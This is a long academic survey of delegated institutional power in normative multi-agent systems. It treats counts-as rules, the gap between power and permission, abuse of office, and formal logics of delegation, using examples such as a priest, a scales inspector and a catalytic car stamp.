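# Agents that act for institutions: delegated power, procedural norms and abuse of power in multi-agent systems

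## How an institution acts through agents

A court, a church, a company or an online marketplace acts through the people and programs that hold roles in it. At the end of a German criminal trial, for example, the presiding judge reads out a judgment that opens with the words "In the name of the people", according to the German government's guide of the same title. If the judgment is a conviction and nobody entitled to appeal does so within a week, the defendant becomes a convicted offender. The judge has only spoken aloud, but many other people now have reason to treat the defendant differently.

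When a judge convicts a defendant in the name of the people, it is hard to say whose act the conviction is. The judge speaks the words, but the same words said at dinner would convict nobody. Most of the people are unaware of the trial, and the legal order cannot itself speak. Philosophers of law and society studied this problem first, and computer scientists took it up when they began to design systems in which many independent programs interact under common rules.

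A multi-agent system is a group of agents, whether people or programs, that interact while each decides its own actions. A norm is a rule that binds the members of a group and guides their conduct. A normative system is a body of norms that a group accepts, such as a legal order or the rulebook of an online community. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) combines these ideas in the normative multi-agent system, where agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the norms specify how far agents may change them. A role is a position in such a system, such as judge, inspector or moderator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* defines roles by their tasks and the rules for performing them. A delegated agent is a person or program that fills such a role and acts in the system's name.

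### Facts that hold because of rules

The existence of Utah is an institutional fact, which holds only because a normative system recognises it, whereas the existence of the planet Earth is a brute fact, which holds regardless of any rules. Both examples come from *The Ontology of Social Reality* (Smith, 2003), a commentary on the philosopher John Searle. Most later work starts from Searle's account of how people get from brute facts to institutional ones.

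Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain kind of piece of paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, points out that the paper's physics and chemistry do not make it money, and a necessary part of the explanation is that people take it to be money. Anyone who denies that it is a twenty-dollar bill is still mistaken, even though this fact depends on people's attitudes.

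The formula can be applied repeatedly, with each result serving as the starting point for the next step. In Searle's example, certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. The conviction works the same way. Noises count as a German sentence, the sentence counts as a judgment because a presiding judge utters it at the end of a trial, and the judgment counts as a final conviction once the week for appeal has passed. The context also includes institutional facts, since the judge became a judge only through an earlier act that counted as an appointment.

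These statuses matter because they carry rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. A parking ticket is a slip of paper that creates a duty to pay. Owning a house gives a person authority over it and a duty to pay tax on it.

Counts-as rules are constitutive norms. They create the status, and with it the possibility of doing certain things, as the rules of chess make it possible to checkmate an opponent. Regulative norms are duties, prohibitions and permissions. They govern conduct that could go on without them, such as driving, which people could do before any rule told them to keep to the right. A practical way to distinguish the two is by what happens when someone fails to conform. A driver on the wrong side of the road has done wrong but has still driven. A bystander who shouts "guilty" from the public gallery may also have done wrong, but has not convicted anyone, because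 the bystander lacks the status that a conviction requires.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules is fundamental. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that a constitutive rule is essentially a naming device. On their view, "money" is a label for conduct that regulative rules already govern ("use the note as a medium of exchange"), and one could drop the label and keep the rules. They illustrate this with a simple model of property, in which two players each follow the strategy "use the land if you occupied it first, do not use it if the other did". Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, answers that these are instructions, and that no set of instructions to use or not use land adds up to a right. An owner does not have to do anything with the land. When Hindriks and Guala summarize the two strategies by saying that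 the first occupier "has the right" to exclusive use, they add a right that the strategies do not contain.

That reply works well against the toy example but less well against the general suspicion, because many roles do seem to rest on activities that can exist without rules. The philosopher Seumas Miller gives the example of surgery, which a skilled person can perform on willing patients without any accreditation, so the activity comes before the official status. Judges look much more like chess pieces than surgeons do, since nobody can convict someone informally. Even if Hindriks and Guala are right, we can still distinguish a forbidden act from an ineffective one in their terms. A forbidden act breaks a rule addressed to the person who acts, while an ineffective act fails to meet the conditions for the label, so the duties that go with the label never arise. We need that distinction to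 study delegated agents, but we probably don't need to settle the rest of the dispute.

### Why the rules need somebody to act for them

Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings, which then decays until only a line of stones is left. The line can still keep intruders out, but only if people accept that they must not cross it. Unlike the wall, which was hard to climb, the stones cannot stop anyone who is willing to ignore them.

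Every normative system exists because enough people accept it, and it has no body or program with which to resist someone who disregards it. The business corporation is a clear example. Searle, taking the point from Barry Smith, observed that no physical object is the corporation. A declaration under the laws of a state such as California creates the company, which then has a postal address, a list of officers and shareholders, and a set of powers and duties that fall on people. It does nothing unless its officers act.

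Software designers can sometimes make violations impossible. A program can reject any bid below the minimum price, for example, so no one needs to watch for low bids. But Boella and colleagues argue that norms in general are soft constraints, which agents can break, so somebody has to monitor behaviour and apply sanctions. Their example is a police agent in an electronic institution. They also object to an older definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo, in which a normative system is a set of agents whose interactions follow norms, because they hold that the system does not contain the agents. The system's ability to act needs no explanation if judges and police are part of it by definition, but if the system is only the norms, that ability depends on agents who are outside it and have their own aims.

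Boella and colleagues describe a two-way dependence between agents and the normative system. Agents use roles such as legislator or police officer to make and enforce norms, and the system, viewed as if it had purposes, uses the agents in those roles to keep order. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi calls this dependence mutual empowerment, which Boella and van der Torre (2008) describe as the system and its agents empowering each other.

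The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thinks that what the Supreme Court of the United States does at a given time is what its justices at that time do. On his view, "the Supreme Court" is a description that, like "the President", picks out whoever holds the office. Ordinary language hides the court's dependence on its justices. In "The Supreme Court ruled that segregation is unconstitutional", the subject is a court that could have had other members, so the court can seem to be something over and above its justices, which Ludwig thinks is an illusion of grammar. Searle and Miller also deny that collective bodies have minds. Peter French holds instead that institutions can be agents in their own right, with a capacity to reason, as do Christian List and Philip Pettit.

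On either answer, a court can rule only if at least some of its justices act. Some formal models treat a normative system as an agent with beliefs and goals, but one can read this as a convenient way to keep track of what the norms require, without accepting that a legal code has goals. On either reading, the conviction in the German courtroom is one act that can be described as the judge speaking or as the court convicting, and a counts-as rule connects the two descriptions.

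### Ability, power and permission

When an official acts, three different things can be in doubt: ability, institutional power and permission. Ability is what the official can bring about in practice. Institutional power is the capacity that rules give the official to create or change institutional facts by acting. The official has permission if no norm forbids the act.

*Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Artikis and Sergot, distinguishes power, permission and ability using a standard example from the logician David Makinson. Church authorities have instructed a priest not to marry a couple if only one of them belongs to the religion, unless both promise to bring up their children in it. The couple make no such promise, but the priest performs the ceremony anyway. They are married under the church's rules because the priest had the power to marry them. However, the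 priest lacked permission to use that power and may be reprimanded or worse. Jones and Sergot added a case in which the priest is too ill to hold the ceremony, and so still has the power but not the ability. A healthy friend of the couple who recites the whole service word for word has the ability but not the power.

Artikis and Sergot call an act valid if the agent had the institutional power to perform it at that moment, and invalid otherwise. They write the distinctions into executable rules for NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods over the internet. If a merchant sends a consumer a valid quote, the consumer has the power to create a contract by accepting it before it expires.

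In one version of the rules, any merchant has the power to send a quote to any consumer, but is permitted to do so only if the consumer asked for one or the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. The eleventh unsolicited quote is therefore valid but forbidden. The consumer can accept it and get a binding contract, and the merchant pays a fine. In a stricter version, the merchant has the power to quote only to consumers who asked. A third unsolicited quote then breaks no rule and brings no fine, but it has no effect, so a consumer who tries to accept it gets no contract. Artikis and Sergot conclude that power and permission have no fixed relation, and that designers have to decide case by case how the two relate.

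The sanctions also differ in whether they remove power. A fine punishes a merchant for doing something forbidden, but the merchant keeps the power to do it. Fines also fail against a merchant with an empty account, who could keep sending forbidden quotes without paying anything. Artikis and Sergot therefore add a rule that suspends any merchant who has sent a single consumer a hundred unsolicited quotes. Suspension removes the merchant's power, so any later quotes are void.

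Abuse of power is the use of an office's power, or the failure to use it, against the conditions or purposes for which the official holds it. It is serious because an official's act can be binding even when the official was not permitted to perform it. If judges lost the power to convict as soon as they took a bribe, a corrupt conviction would be void and the defendant would legally be free. An institution could try to make every improper act void in this way, but that would harm people who rely on official acts and cannot check the official's instructions. In Makinson's example, the couple would find themselves unmarried because the priest failed to obtain a promise. Protecting such people is a plausible reason to let many improper acts stand and punish the official instead, though doing so leaves officials able to cause harm through binding acts.

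### Programs in official roles

A program that hides a post, suspends an account or issues a certificate does on a small scale what the judge does. It changes some stored data, which is a brute fact, and the platform's rules make that change count as a suspension or a certification. Searle's formula does not require X to be a human act. On his account, people must accept the institution for it to exist, but it seems that the program need not accept or understand anything, so long as people treat its outputs as official.

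Searle insists that the magnetic traces on a bank's disks only represent money. By the same reasoning, a database entry that reads "suspended" only represents a suspension, and it can be wrong. A bug or an intruder may change the entry when no agent with the power to suspend anyone has acted.

*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* (2023) observes that computational systems with normative expressions generally treat a lack of permission to do something as a lack of power to do it. This is harmless for a locked file, but for a moderating program it leaves no way to record the most important case, in which the program had the power to ban a user and the ban took effect, but the program should not have used that power.

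In the NetBill rules, a trusted third party called the Intermediation Server stands between merchant and consumer. A full version of the rules would give the server the power to move money out of a merchant's account and a duty to do so when a fine falls due. Artikis and Sergot leave these steps out and assume that the server always fulfils its obligations, so the fine appears only as a lower balance. The assumption is reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves the server's conduct as an official out of the model. A real server might miss violations, fine merchants who had done nothing wrong, or favour a merchant whose owner also wrote the server's code.

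The merchants and consumers, by contrast, are not trusted in this way. Artikis and Sergot call a multi-agent system open when outsiders cannot see how its members work inside, the members need not share an aim, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Those conditions can hold for the enforcers as easily as for the merchants and consumers. When they do, the system needs norms for its officials, which legal theorists call procedural norms. In *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2008) describe these as norms that motivate agents in official roles to recognise violations and apply sanctions, and note that researchers now discuss them for software agents as well as for lawyers and police.

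### Kinds of evidence

Logical models of delegated power can show that a set of definitions is consistent and what follows from it, for instance that an act can be both valid and forbidden without contradiction. They do not show how often officials commit such acts. Game-theoretic models add payoffs, so they can show when taking bribes is worthwhile and whether honest enforcement can last in a population. These results depend on the payoffs the modeller chose, which may not match those in a real police force.

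Evidence of how agents behave has to come from observation. In laboratory experiments, researchers give some participants power to punish others and vary the conditions at random. This lets them identify causes, but the experiments usually involve small sums of money and last an hour or two. Simulations that put language models in official roles are easy to repeat and vary. They show how particular models act under particular instructions, but extending the findings to other models, let alone to human officials, requires further evidence. Cases from public administration involve real offices and the people affected by their decisions. An inquiry can establish that a failure happened and often trace how, but most inquiries begin because something has gone wrong, so a collection of them is a poor guide to how common the failure is.

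## Mutual empowerment between an institution and its agents

A woman who gives herself up to a police officer surrenders to the institution the officer represents, rather than to the officer as a person. Castelfranchi used this example in an article on the micro-macro constitution of power, meaning how power arises among individuals and in groups. Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005) repeat it in *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason About Being Part of a Group* to argue that the group has the real power over the woman, and that the officer has a power the group has transferred.

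An institution needs police officers to carry out its arrests, and the officers need the institution for what they do to count as an arrest rather than as a stranger grabbing somebody's arm. Castelfranchi calls this mutual empowerment. In Boella and van der Torre's account, agents receive institutional power from the normative system, along with goals to pursue on its behalf. They call this combination delegation of power and define it in logic. In return, the agents are responsible for recognising which institutional facts follow from the brute facts. For example, a town's market rules may provide that a scale accurate to within five grams counts as fit for trade, but somebody has to put a weight on the scale and read the dial.

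### What each side gives the other

Carabelea and colleagues worked out the half of the relation in which agents empower the group. In their definitions, an agent has the power of doing something if it has the skills, the resources and the permissions to do it. Their word "power" therefore covers ability and permission but not institutional power. An agent can put such a power at somebody else's disposal. It keeps the skill and the permission, but no longer decides when to use them, and the other party gains an "indirect power":

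$$\mathrm{IndPower}(Y,p) \;=_{def}\; \exists X\,[\mathrm{PowerOf}(X,p) \wedge \mathrm{TransferredTo}(X,Y,p)]$$

Y has an indirect power p if some agent X has the power p and has transferred control over its use to Y. Their example is a football team with a rule that all players wear the same kit. Once a player goes along with the rule, the team decides what he wears, although he still dresses himself. The transfer has limits. The coach can tell a player to run to a certain position, because the role of coach carries authority over moves, but the player chooses which foot to kick with.

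A group cannot act by itself, so on these definitions all its powers to do things must be indirect. This captures one half of Castelfranchi's idea fairly precisely. The model develops the other half less fully. Agents who join a group gain resources, permissions (to use the group's printer, for example) and sometimes authority over other members, but Carabelea and colleagues leave what they call institutional empowerment for later work.

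Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions*, argue that an official's act achieves its effect only through the thoughts and behaviour of other people who recognise it. The participants see one person's act and treat it as an institutional act, but the institutional act is in fact collective. On their analysis, the official's power is a sort of collective permission. They use "permission" more loosely than in Makinson's example of the priest. It seems to mean roughly that the collective lets the official's act count and behaves accordingly.

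### The loop, step by step

Suppose the traders and shoppers in a market town accept a rule that the town council appoints an inspector of scales each year. Their acceptance creates the office before anyone holds it. The council then appoints Anna, and the office gives her a power she lacked as a private person. If she scratches her mark on a scale, the scale counts as certified. She will lose that power when she leaves office.

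Anna tests forty scales and marks thirty-five of them. Until she did so, no one had used the market rules to separate good scales from bad ones. Her marks matter because other people act on them. Shoppers buy from marked scales without bringing their own weights, traders with unmarked scales lose customers, and people who quarrel over short weight look for the mark. If this works tolerably well, people have a reason to keep accepting the inspector's office, and next year's inspector starts with the acceptance that Anna's work helped to maintain.

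The claim that acceptance creates the office and the office confers the power is conceptual, since being the inspector just means holding a position that people accept under the rules. The claims that Anna's marks change what shoppers do and that good inspection maintains acceptance are causal, and either could be false in a particular town. For example, shoppers might go on trusting the mark out of habit, however badly the inspector worked.

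### Whether the loop is circular

If Anna gets her power from the institution and the institution gets its power from Anna, it is hard to see how either came to have any, because each would need to have power before it could give any to the other.

Much of this worry goes away because the institution and Anna give each other different things. The institution gives Anna a status that makes her scratch count as a certification. Anna gives the institution her eyesight, her hands and her time, all of which she had before anyone appointed her.

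That reply is incomplete, because the scratch does nothing unless other people treat it as a certification, and neither Anna nor the rulebook can make them. On Tummolini and Castelfranchi's analysis, the scratch gains its force when enough shoppers let it guide their choice to walk past a stall or buy from it, which they can already do without anybody giving them the power. Their acceptance is not an official act, so no office has to authorize it, and the chain of empowerment ends with them. This year's inspections do help to sustain next year's acceptance, but that loop is not viciously circular, because each step depends only on earlier ones.

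A subtler circularity remains in what people accept. They accept that Anna is the inspector, but being the inspector means holding an office that people accept. Describing their acceptance purely as conduct, such as relying on marked scales and avoiding the others, meets Searle's reply to Hindriks and Guala again, because a habit of relying on marks does not add up to an authority to issue them. It seems better to say that people accept particular rights and duties, for instance that a trader may use a marked scale but not an unmarked one. "Inspector" is then a name for whoever can create those rights and duties. This makes the definition less circular, though it takes the idea of a right for granted.

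The reply does not require everybody to have agreed to the rules, although "acceptance" may suggest that. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a norm binds people whether or not they consent to it, but that they must recognise it as a norm and acknowledge its authority, which they can do even while disobeying it. He describes citizens as "subjects" rather than cooperators, because they follow norms without having to share or understand the purpose behind them. A town can therefore ground the inspector's office even if everyone in it grumbles about her. This makes the reply stronger but less reassuring, because it grounds unjust offices just as well as fair ones.

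### When officials refuse to act

If Anna alone stops marking scales, the council can appoint Ben, because the power belongs to the office. In Carabelea and colleagues' terms, an institution depends on an agent for a goal if every plan for reaching the goal contains a step that the agent can take and the institution cannot. They also distinguish OR-dependence, where any one of several agents would do, from AND-dependence, where the plan needs all of them. If any of ten inspectors can certify scales, one refusal does the town little harm. Requiring two signatures on each certificate is a common safeguard against a dishonest official, but if the signatures must come from two particular officers, either of them can stop certification altogether.

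Suppose the councillors refuse as well. Appointing an inspector is itself an official act, so under the existing rules nobody can replace Anna. The residents could meet and accept a new way of choosing inspectors, but they would be founding the office again rather than using it.

Punishing the refusers has the same difficulty. Carabelea and colleagues leave disobedient agents to the group's enforcement mechanisms, such as penalties and lower reputations. A penalty requires another official who is willing to impose it, but the neighbours can lower Anna's reputation without holding any office. Their disapproval may therefore be effective even when every official has stopped working, provided that they want the scales inspected.

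In the model, an agent who refuses the group's request never makes its power available to the group, so it keeps the decision for itself. Carabelea and colleagues leave further questions about refusal to other work, so the model does not cover an official who takes office and later refuses one order. That case probably matters more in practice. A police officer who has accepted the job still controls her own actions, and the institution controls them only while she cooperates. This dependence on her is a weakness if she is lazy or corrupt, but it can protect the public from a bad order.

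### When the public stops recognising officials

A trader who hides an unmarked scale under the counter disobeys the market rules, but hiding it shows that he recognises them. As Castelfranchi puts it, people can refuse to do what a norm requires, but they cannot cancel the duty by refusing. If traders use unmarked scales openly and no shopper minds, however, Anna can still scratch her mark, and it still counts as a certification under the rulebook in the town hall, but nobody behaves differently because of it.

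Anna still has her institutional power if we read "conferred by rules" as referring only to the text of the rulebook. But institutional facts exist only while people accept the system, so it is more accurate to say that she has a power under rules no longer in force.

The opposite case is Carl, an impostor whom nobody appointed. He copies the mark, and the whole town relies on it, so his marks have the same practical effect as Anna's even though he has no power to certify anything. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) offers one formal model of such cases. When someone performs an act, the model updates the powers and duties that its policy attaches to that act, whether or not the person had the power to perform it. The model uses power only to assess whether the act was formally legitimate. It leaves open whether an unempowered act achieves its intended institutional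 effect.

One reason to call Carl's certifications void, even while they work, is that the shoppers trust him because they believe the council appointed him, and would presumably stop if they learned the truth. They accept the rule about who may certify, and Carl profits from their mistaken belief that he meets it. If they learned the truth and still relied on his marks, it would be more natural to say that the town had gained a second inspector.

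Since people can make such mistakes, officials need visible signs of office. Castelfranchi lists uniforms, role symbols and documents, which show that the official does not speak, monitor or punish in his own name. He calls the transition from "the prince's thugs to policemen" a fundamental historical change, although he also thinks there is something sham and hypocritical in it. On his account, enforcers become police partly because people see them differently, so the change can reverse. Officers whom the public no longer recognises can still detain people by force, but they are then close to being the prince's thugs.

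### Three accounts of acting for an institution

The loop explains how Anna's mark has consequences, but not why the certification is the town's act as well as hers. One answer uses the legal ideas of representation and mandate. A representative has the capacity to act in a principal's name, so that the consequences fall on the principal. A mandate is a duty to act as the principal has requested. Either can exist without the other. A partner may be able to sign for a firm even if nobody has asked her to. A friend who has promised to look for a flat for you has a mandate but cannot bind you to a lease. Anna has both, which closely resembles Boella and van der Torre's combination of institutional power and a delegated goal, except that she has a duty instead of a goal.

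In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken analyse representation as "normative replacement". The representative takes on some of the principal's claims, duties and powers. These remain primarily the principal's, but only the representative can now act on them. For instance, a client who has authorised a lawyer to negotiate cannot negotiate directly without first withdrawing the authorisation. Representatives have some discretion and may disagree with the people they represent. They can even act on those people's behalf while acting against their interests. This helps in thinking about abuse of power, because it allows a corrupt certification to be an act on behalf of the town.

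Unlike the client, the town's rules could never have inspected a scale themselves. But parents can represent a baby, who cannot negotiate either. So it seems that the represented party must be able to have claims and duties, but need not be able to act.

In role-based accounts, as Gab explains them in *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, an institution acts when its members carry out the tasks and functions of their roles. Ludwig's view of the Supreme Court is one such account, and Olga Pacheco and José Carmo's 2003 logical work on organised collective agency also relies on roles. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a separate, mysterious principal behind the inspector and the councillors.

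This account has more trouble with misconduct. If Anna certifies a crooked scale for a bribe, she is not carrying out the task of an inspector, yet the scale may well count as certified. A defender could say that marking scales is the task and marking them honestly is a further duty, but then somebody has to decide which parts of a job description define the role. Gab thinks that role-based theories explain too little about how people relate to their roles. He proposes that acting in a role is a form of perspective taking, in which a person internalises and idealises the role. That describes a conscientious judge well, but its implications are less clear for a cynical judge whose judgments are just as binding.

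Philosophers of proxy agency return to the principal and set more conditions on it. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, holds that both the proxy and the principal must be agents that can act intentionally. When the principal authorises the proxy, it transfers one of its own normative capacities. It can transfer only what it has, so someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. If the proxy stays within the limits of the transferred power, the principal is the author of the act. Following Ludwig, Garcia-Godinez adds that third parties must be able to recognise who holds the roles of principal and proxy, which fits well with what Tummolini and Castelfranchi say about recognition.

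This account fits a company whose board votes to appoint a chief executive, but not a bare body of norms, because norms cannot authorise anyone. In the market town, the principal is then most naturally the townspeople, or the council acting for them. But someone must also authorise the council, and this regress stops only if the townspeople can act together without a proxy.

Whether an act counts as the institution's also depends on the limits of the agent's power. If the church's instruction to obtain a promise limited the priest's power to marry couples, a wedding without the promise would not be the church's act, although the couple are married under its rules. Garcia-Godinez can avoid this result by treating the instruction as a separate duty, since he distinguishes power from permission. But then we need that distinction, as well as authorship, to determine which acts are valid.

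### Whether the institution is an agent

These accounts disagree about what an institution has to be. Representation requires that it can have claims and duties, role-based accounts require only people in roles, and proxy agency requires that it be an agent. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the theorists have different things in mind. Gab gives a minimal definition of agency as the capacity to bring about change on the basis of states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He warns that philosophers developed such concepts for individuals and that they may not apply to groups. A rulebook does not meet Gab's definition. A council that gathers evidence, votes and revises its decisions comes much closer, and List and Pettit really disagree with Ludwig about such bodies.

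Researchers who build normative systems mostly do not need to take a side. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre say that they attribute mental attitudes to social entities as a metaphor. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), the legal theorist Ruiter goes further and calls an institution a kind of "social agent", which exists through agents who practise it and comply with its rules. Defining institutions by compliance brings back the problem of the bribed inspector, whose certifications take effect even though she is not complying.

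The question matters more when something goes wrong. Gab quotes the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's view that calling a group morally responsible is only a shorthand, and a somewhat dangerous one, for blaming certain individuals. Garcia-Godinez thinks that principals and proxies can both bear responsibility, and that the principal's share depends on whether the act fell within the proxy's power. On Velasquez's view, shoppers cheated with the crooked scale Anna certified can blame her and perhaps the councillors who ignored complaints. On Garcia-Godinez's view, they might also be able to blame the town, if certifying that scale was within her power.

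Conceptual analysis can show that an institution depends on its officials and on public recognition, but not how much of either it can lose. That depends on how readily people, or language models, in official roles refuse orders, and on whether officials' honest work maintains public acceptance. If a third of shoppers stopped trusting the inspector's mark, a market might carry on for years or empty within a week, and we can't work out which from the concept of an inspector alone.

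## A logic of delegated power

When a priest marries a couple, the priest's declaration counts as the church's act. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave this relation a logical form in *A formal characterisation of institutionalised power* (1996), and much later work either builds on their analysis or argues with it. They write the priest's power roughly as

$$E_x A \;\Rightarrow_s\; E_s F$$

Here $E_x A$ means that agent x sees to it that A, and the double arrow means "counts in institution s as". Suppose x is the priest, s is the church, A is that the declaration is made, and F is that the couple are married. The formula then means that the priest making the declaration counts, in the church, as the church seeing to it that the couple are married.

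The double arrow cannot be the ordinary "if ... then" of classical logic. Classically, "if A then B" entails "if A then B or C", whatever C is. Jones and Sergot point out that the priest's words would then also count as a means of guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the couple are married, which is bizarre. They therefore give counts-as a conditional of its own, which doesn't allow that step, and tie it to ordinary logic with a weaker principle:

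$$(A \Rightarrow_s B) \;\rightarrow\; D_s(A \rightarrow B)$$

If A counts as B in institution s, then "if A then B" is one of the constraints in force in s. The operator $D_s$ limits the result to that institution. For example, a couple married under church rules may not be married under civil law.

### Counts-as as classification

*The many faces of counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2008) starts from the simpler idea that counts-as statements classify things. For example, saying that a catalytic car counts as an ecological vehicle in a town's traffic code places catalytic cars in a legal category. The paper then distinguishes three readings of "X counts as Y in context c", which differ in strength.

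Contextual classification requires only that every X is a Y in all the situations that belong to c, or $[c](X \rightarrow Y)$. Links that hold everywhere also satisfy this condition. For example, catalytic cars count as cars under the traffic code, but they are cars in every other context too. Proper contextual classification excludes such cases by requiring that the link between X and Y does not hold universally. For a constitutive rule, "X is Y" must also be one of the rules that define the context. If the code contains the rules "catalytic cars are ecological vehicles" and "ecological vehicles are exempt from the smog ban", then catalytic cars are exempt under the code. That is a proper classification but not a constitutive rule, because it follows from the code's rules without being one of them.

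This clarification is useful, since people do use "counts as" in all these ways. But it makes it look as if one could deduce institutional facts from just the rules and a description of the car. Sileno, Boer and van Engers complain that the literature mostly treats counts-as as classification, although in the simplest case an agent creates, changes or destroys an institutional fact by doing something. They think logical conditionals cannot capture the whole structure of constitutive rules, and propose supervenience instead. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does.

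### The catalytic car

Boella and van der Torre (2006) make a related objection in *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems*, using the case of a car with a catalytic converter. Under the traffic rules, such cars were supposed to count as ecological vehicles, but the driver got a fine because the car lacked the stamp an office uses to recognise ecological vehicles.

This fine followed from the way the system worked. The converter gave the office a reason to recognise the car as an ecological vehicle, but the car had no ecological status until the office did so. On the classificatory reading the fine looks like a mistake, because the car was an X, every X is a Y, and so it would have been an ecological vehicle from the moment it left the factory. Boella and van der Torre conclude that in many cases an institutional fact follows from a brute fact only through an official's act of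 recognition.

The case is a weaker objection to Jones and Sergot's account than to a purely classificatory one. Their formula already has an agent on the left of the arrow, so they could write that the clerk's stamping counts as the office's recognising the car. But the formula leaves out the converter, so it gives the clerk a power to recognise cars without connecting that power to the cars she is there to recognise.

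### Rules with an input and an output

To make the connection, Boella and van der Torre use their metaphor of the normative system as an agent. Its goals are obligations and other aims, and its beliefs are counts-as rules. These beliefs are public, unlike a person's, because people cannot follow norms they cannot find out about. A fact p then counts as q in context C for the normative system n if and only if n believes that q is a consequence of p together with C.

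The "beliefs" and "goals" are sets of rules in input/output logic, which David Makinson (the author of the priest example) developed with van der Torre. A rule $P \rightarrow q$ has a set of conditions P as its input and a single conclusion q as its output. The conclusion may be something to believe, to want or to require, depending on whose rule it is and what it is for. One feeds in a description of the situation and reads off what comes out. Three principles allow people to derive new rules from old ones:

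- *Strengthening the input.* If a stamp makes a car ecological, then a stamp on a red car makes it ecological.
- *Reasoning by cases.* If a stamp makes a petrol car ecological, and also makes a car that doesn't run on petrol ecological, then a stamp makes a car ecological.
- *Chaining.* If a stamp makes a car ecological, and a stamped ecological car is exempt from the smog ban, then a stamp makes a car exempt.

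Different versions of the logic use different combinations of these. Chaining matters most for institutions, because official statuses build on one another, as in Searle's example of noises that end up as a contract.

The principle they leave out is identity, $p \rightarrow p$, under which every input is also an output. Boella and van der Torre had accepted it in earlier work. But if counts-as rules obey identity, then having a catalytic converter counts as having a catalytic converter, and a brute fact becomes one of the system's legal categories. In their work on constitutive norms, Boella and van der Torre reject this because they regard brute facts and legal categories as different sorts of thing. Leaving out identity also has a practical benefit, because the output of the belief rules then contains only statuses that the system has recognised, rather than a mix of those statuses and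 whatever facts were entered.

Goals give an even better reason to drop identity. If a system's goals obeyed it, then whenever someone drove an unstamped car through the centre, the system would have the goal that someone do so.

Grossi and colleagues can block "X counts as X" in another way. The statement is true under contextual classification, but it fails the test for proper classification because "every X is an X" holds universally. Jones and Sergot's problem with Nixon also disappears in the simplified logic, because Boella and van der Torre allow only a single fact or its negation as an output, which rules out "married or Nixon is impeached". Fuller versions of input/output logic let users weaken outputs, so they would need another answer to the problem.

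Strengthening the input creates a difficulty because most legal rules have exceptions. Boella and van der Torre use the example of a society in which fencing a field makes it one's property. Suppose the rules make an exception for fields beside a river. A fenced riverside field is still a fenced field, so it is property if the input is strengthened, but the exception implies that it is not. The logic resolves this conflict using the largest sets of rules that give a consistent result in the situation, with a priority ordering to choose among them. If the exception ranks higher, the field is not property.

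The town could also have permitted people to enter riverside property, and walkers would have noticed no difference. But if the field is not property at all, every other norm about property, such as a tax on it, also stops applying. This is the main reason to have legal categories. A system could find the same violations if its ban on trespassing listed every condition under which land is off limits, but the ban would need rewriting whenever those conditions changed. With a category of property, the legislator only has to change one constitutive rule, though the system has more rules in total.

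"Ecological vehicle" is such a category. The smog ban does not refer to converters or stamps, so the town can change which cars qualify, or which office recognises them, without amending the ban.

### Three levels of description

Boella and van der Torre keep the simple rule "a catalytic car counts as an ecological vehicle" as a more abstract description of the same institution. They distinguish three levels of abstraction.

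At the most abstract level, recognition is automatic inference. The system has the belief rule "if catalytic, then ecological", so a car with a catalytic converter has that status without any further act. At the intermediate level, recognition is an act of the normative system. The system has the goal that catalytic cars be ecological vehicles and achieves this by recognising them as such, much as people say the state issued a passport. At the most concrete level, recognition is an act of an agent. The clerk stamps the car, and the system therefore regards it as ecological.

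People often move between these levels easily. Someone choosing a car can safely think "catalytic, so I can drive in town", but should think about the clerk when disputing a fine.

At the abstract level a car is ecological if it has a catalytic converter, and at the concrete level it is ecological if it has the clerk's stamp. The two descriptions agree on every car, and the automatic one is safe, exactly when the clerk stamps all the cars with converters and no others. Anyone who uses the simple rule is therefore making an unstated assumption about how well the office works. That assumption is nearly true in many offices, which is presumably why so many logicians found the simple rule good enough.

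However, the concrete level still contains an automatic step. The stamp directly makes the car ecological, without another official having to recognise it. If every institutional fact needed an official's recognition, a second clerk would have to certify that the stamp was real, a third would have to certify the second's certificate, and so on. Boella and van der Torre avoid this regress by claiming only that *many* institutional facts depend on an official's act. Their analysis moves the automatic step from the converter, which is hidden under the car and takes some expertise to check, to the stamp, which anyone can see. This probably helps institutions a good deal, but somebody still has to read the stamp correctly.

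### The definition of delegated power

Delegated power combines a goal and a counts-as rule. In slightly simplified notation, the normative system n has delegated to agent a the power to make y true in circumstances x, by means of her act z, if and only if

$$(\{x\} \rightarrow y) \in G_n^a \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\{z\} \rightarrow y) \in \mathit{out}(B_n)$$

$G_n^a$ is the set of n's goals that n has distributed to a, meaning that a is supposed to achieve them. $B_n$ is the set of n's belief rules, and $\mathit{out}(B_n)$ contains those rules and everything that follows from them. In words, the system has given agent a the goal "if x then y", and the system believes that a's act z makes y true.

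In the stamp example, n is the town's traffic system and a is the clerk. The brute facts are x, that the car has a catalytic converter, and z, that the clerk has stamped the car. The only institutional fact is y, that the car is an ecological vehicle. The goal clause gives the clerk the goal that a car be an ecological vehicle if it has a catalytic converter. Under the belief clause, a car with her stamp is an ecological vehicle.

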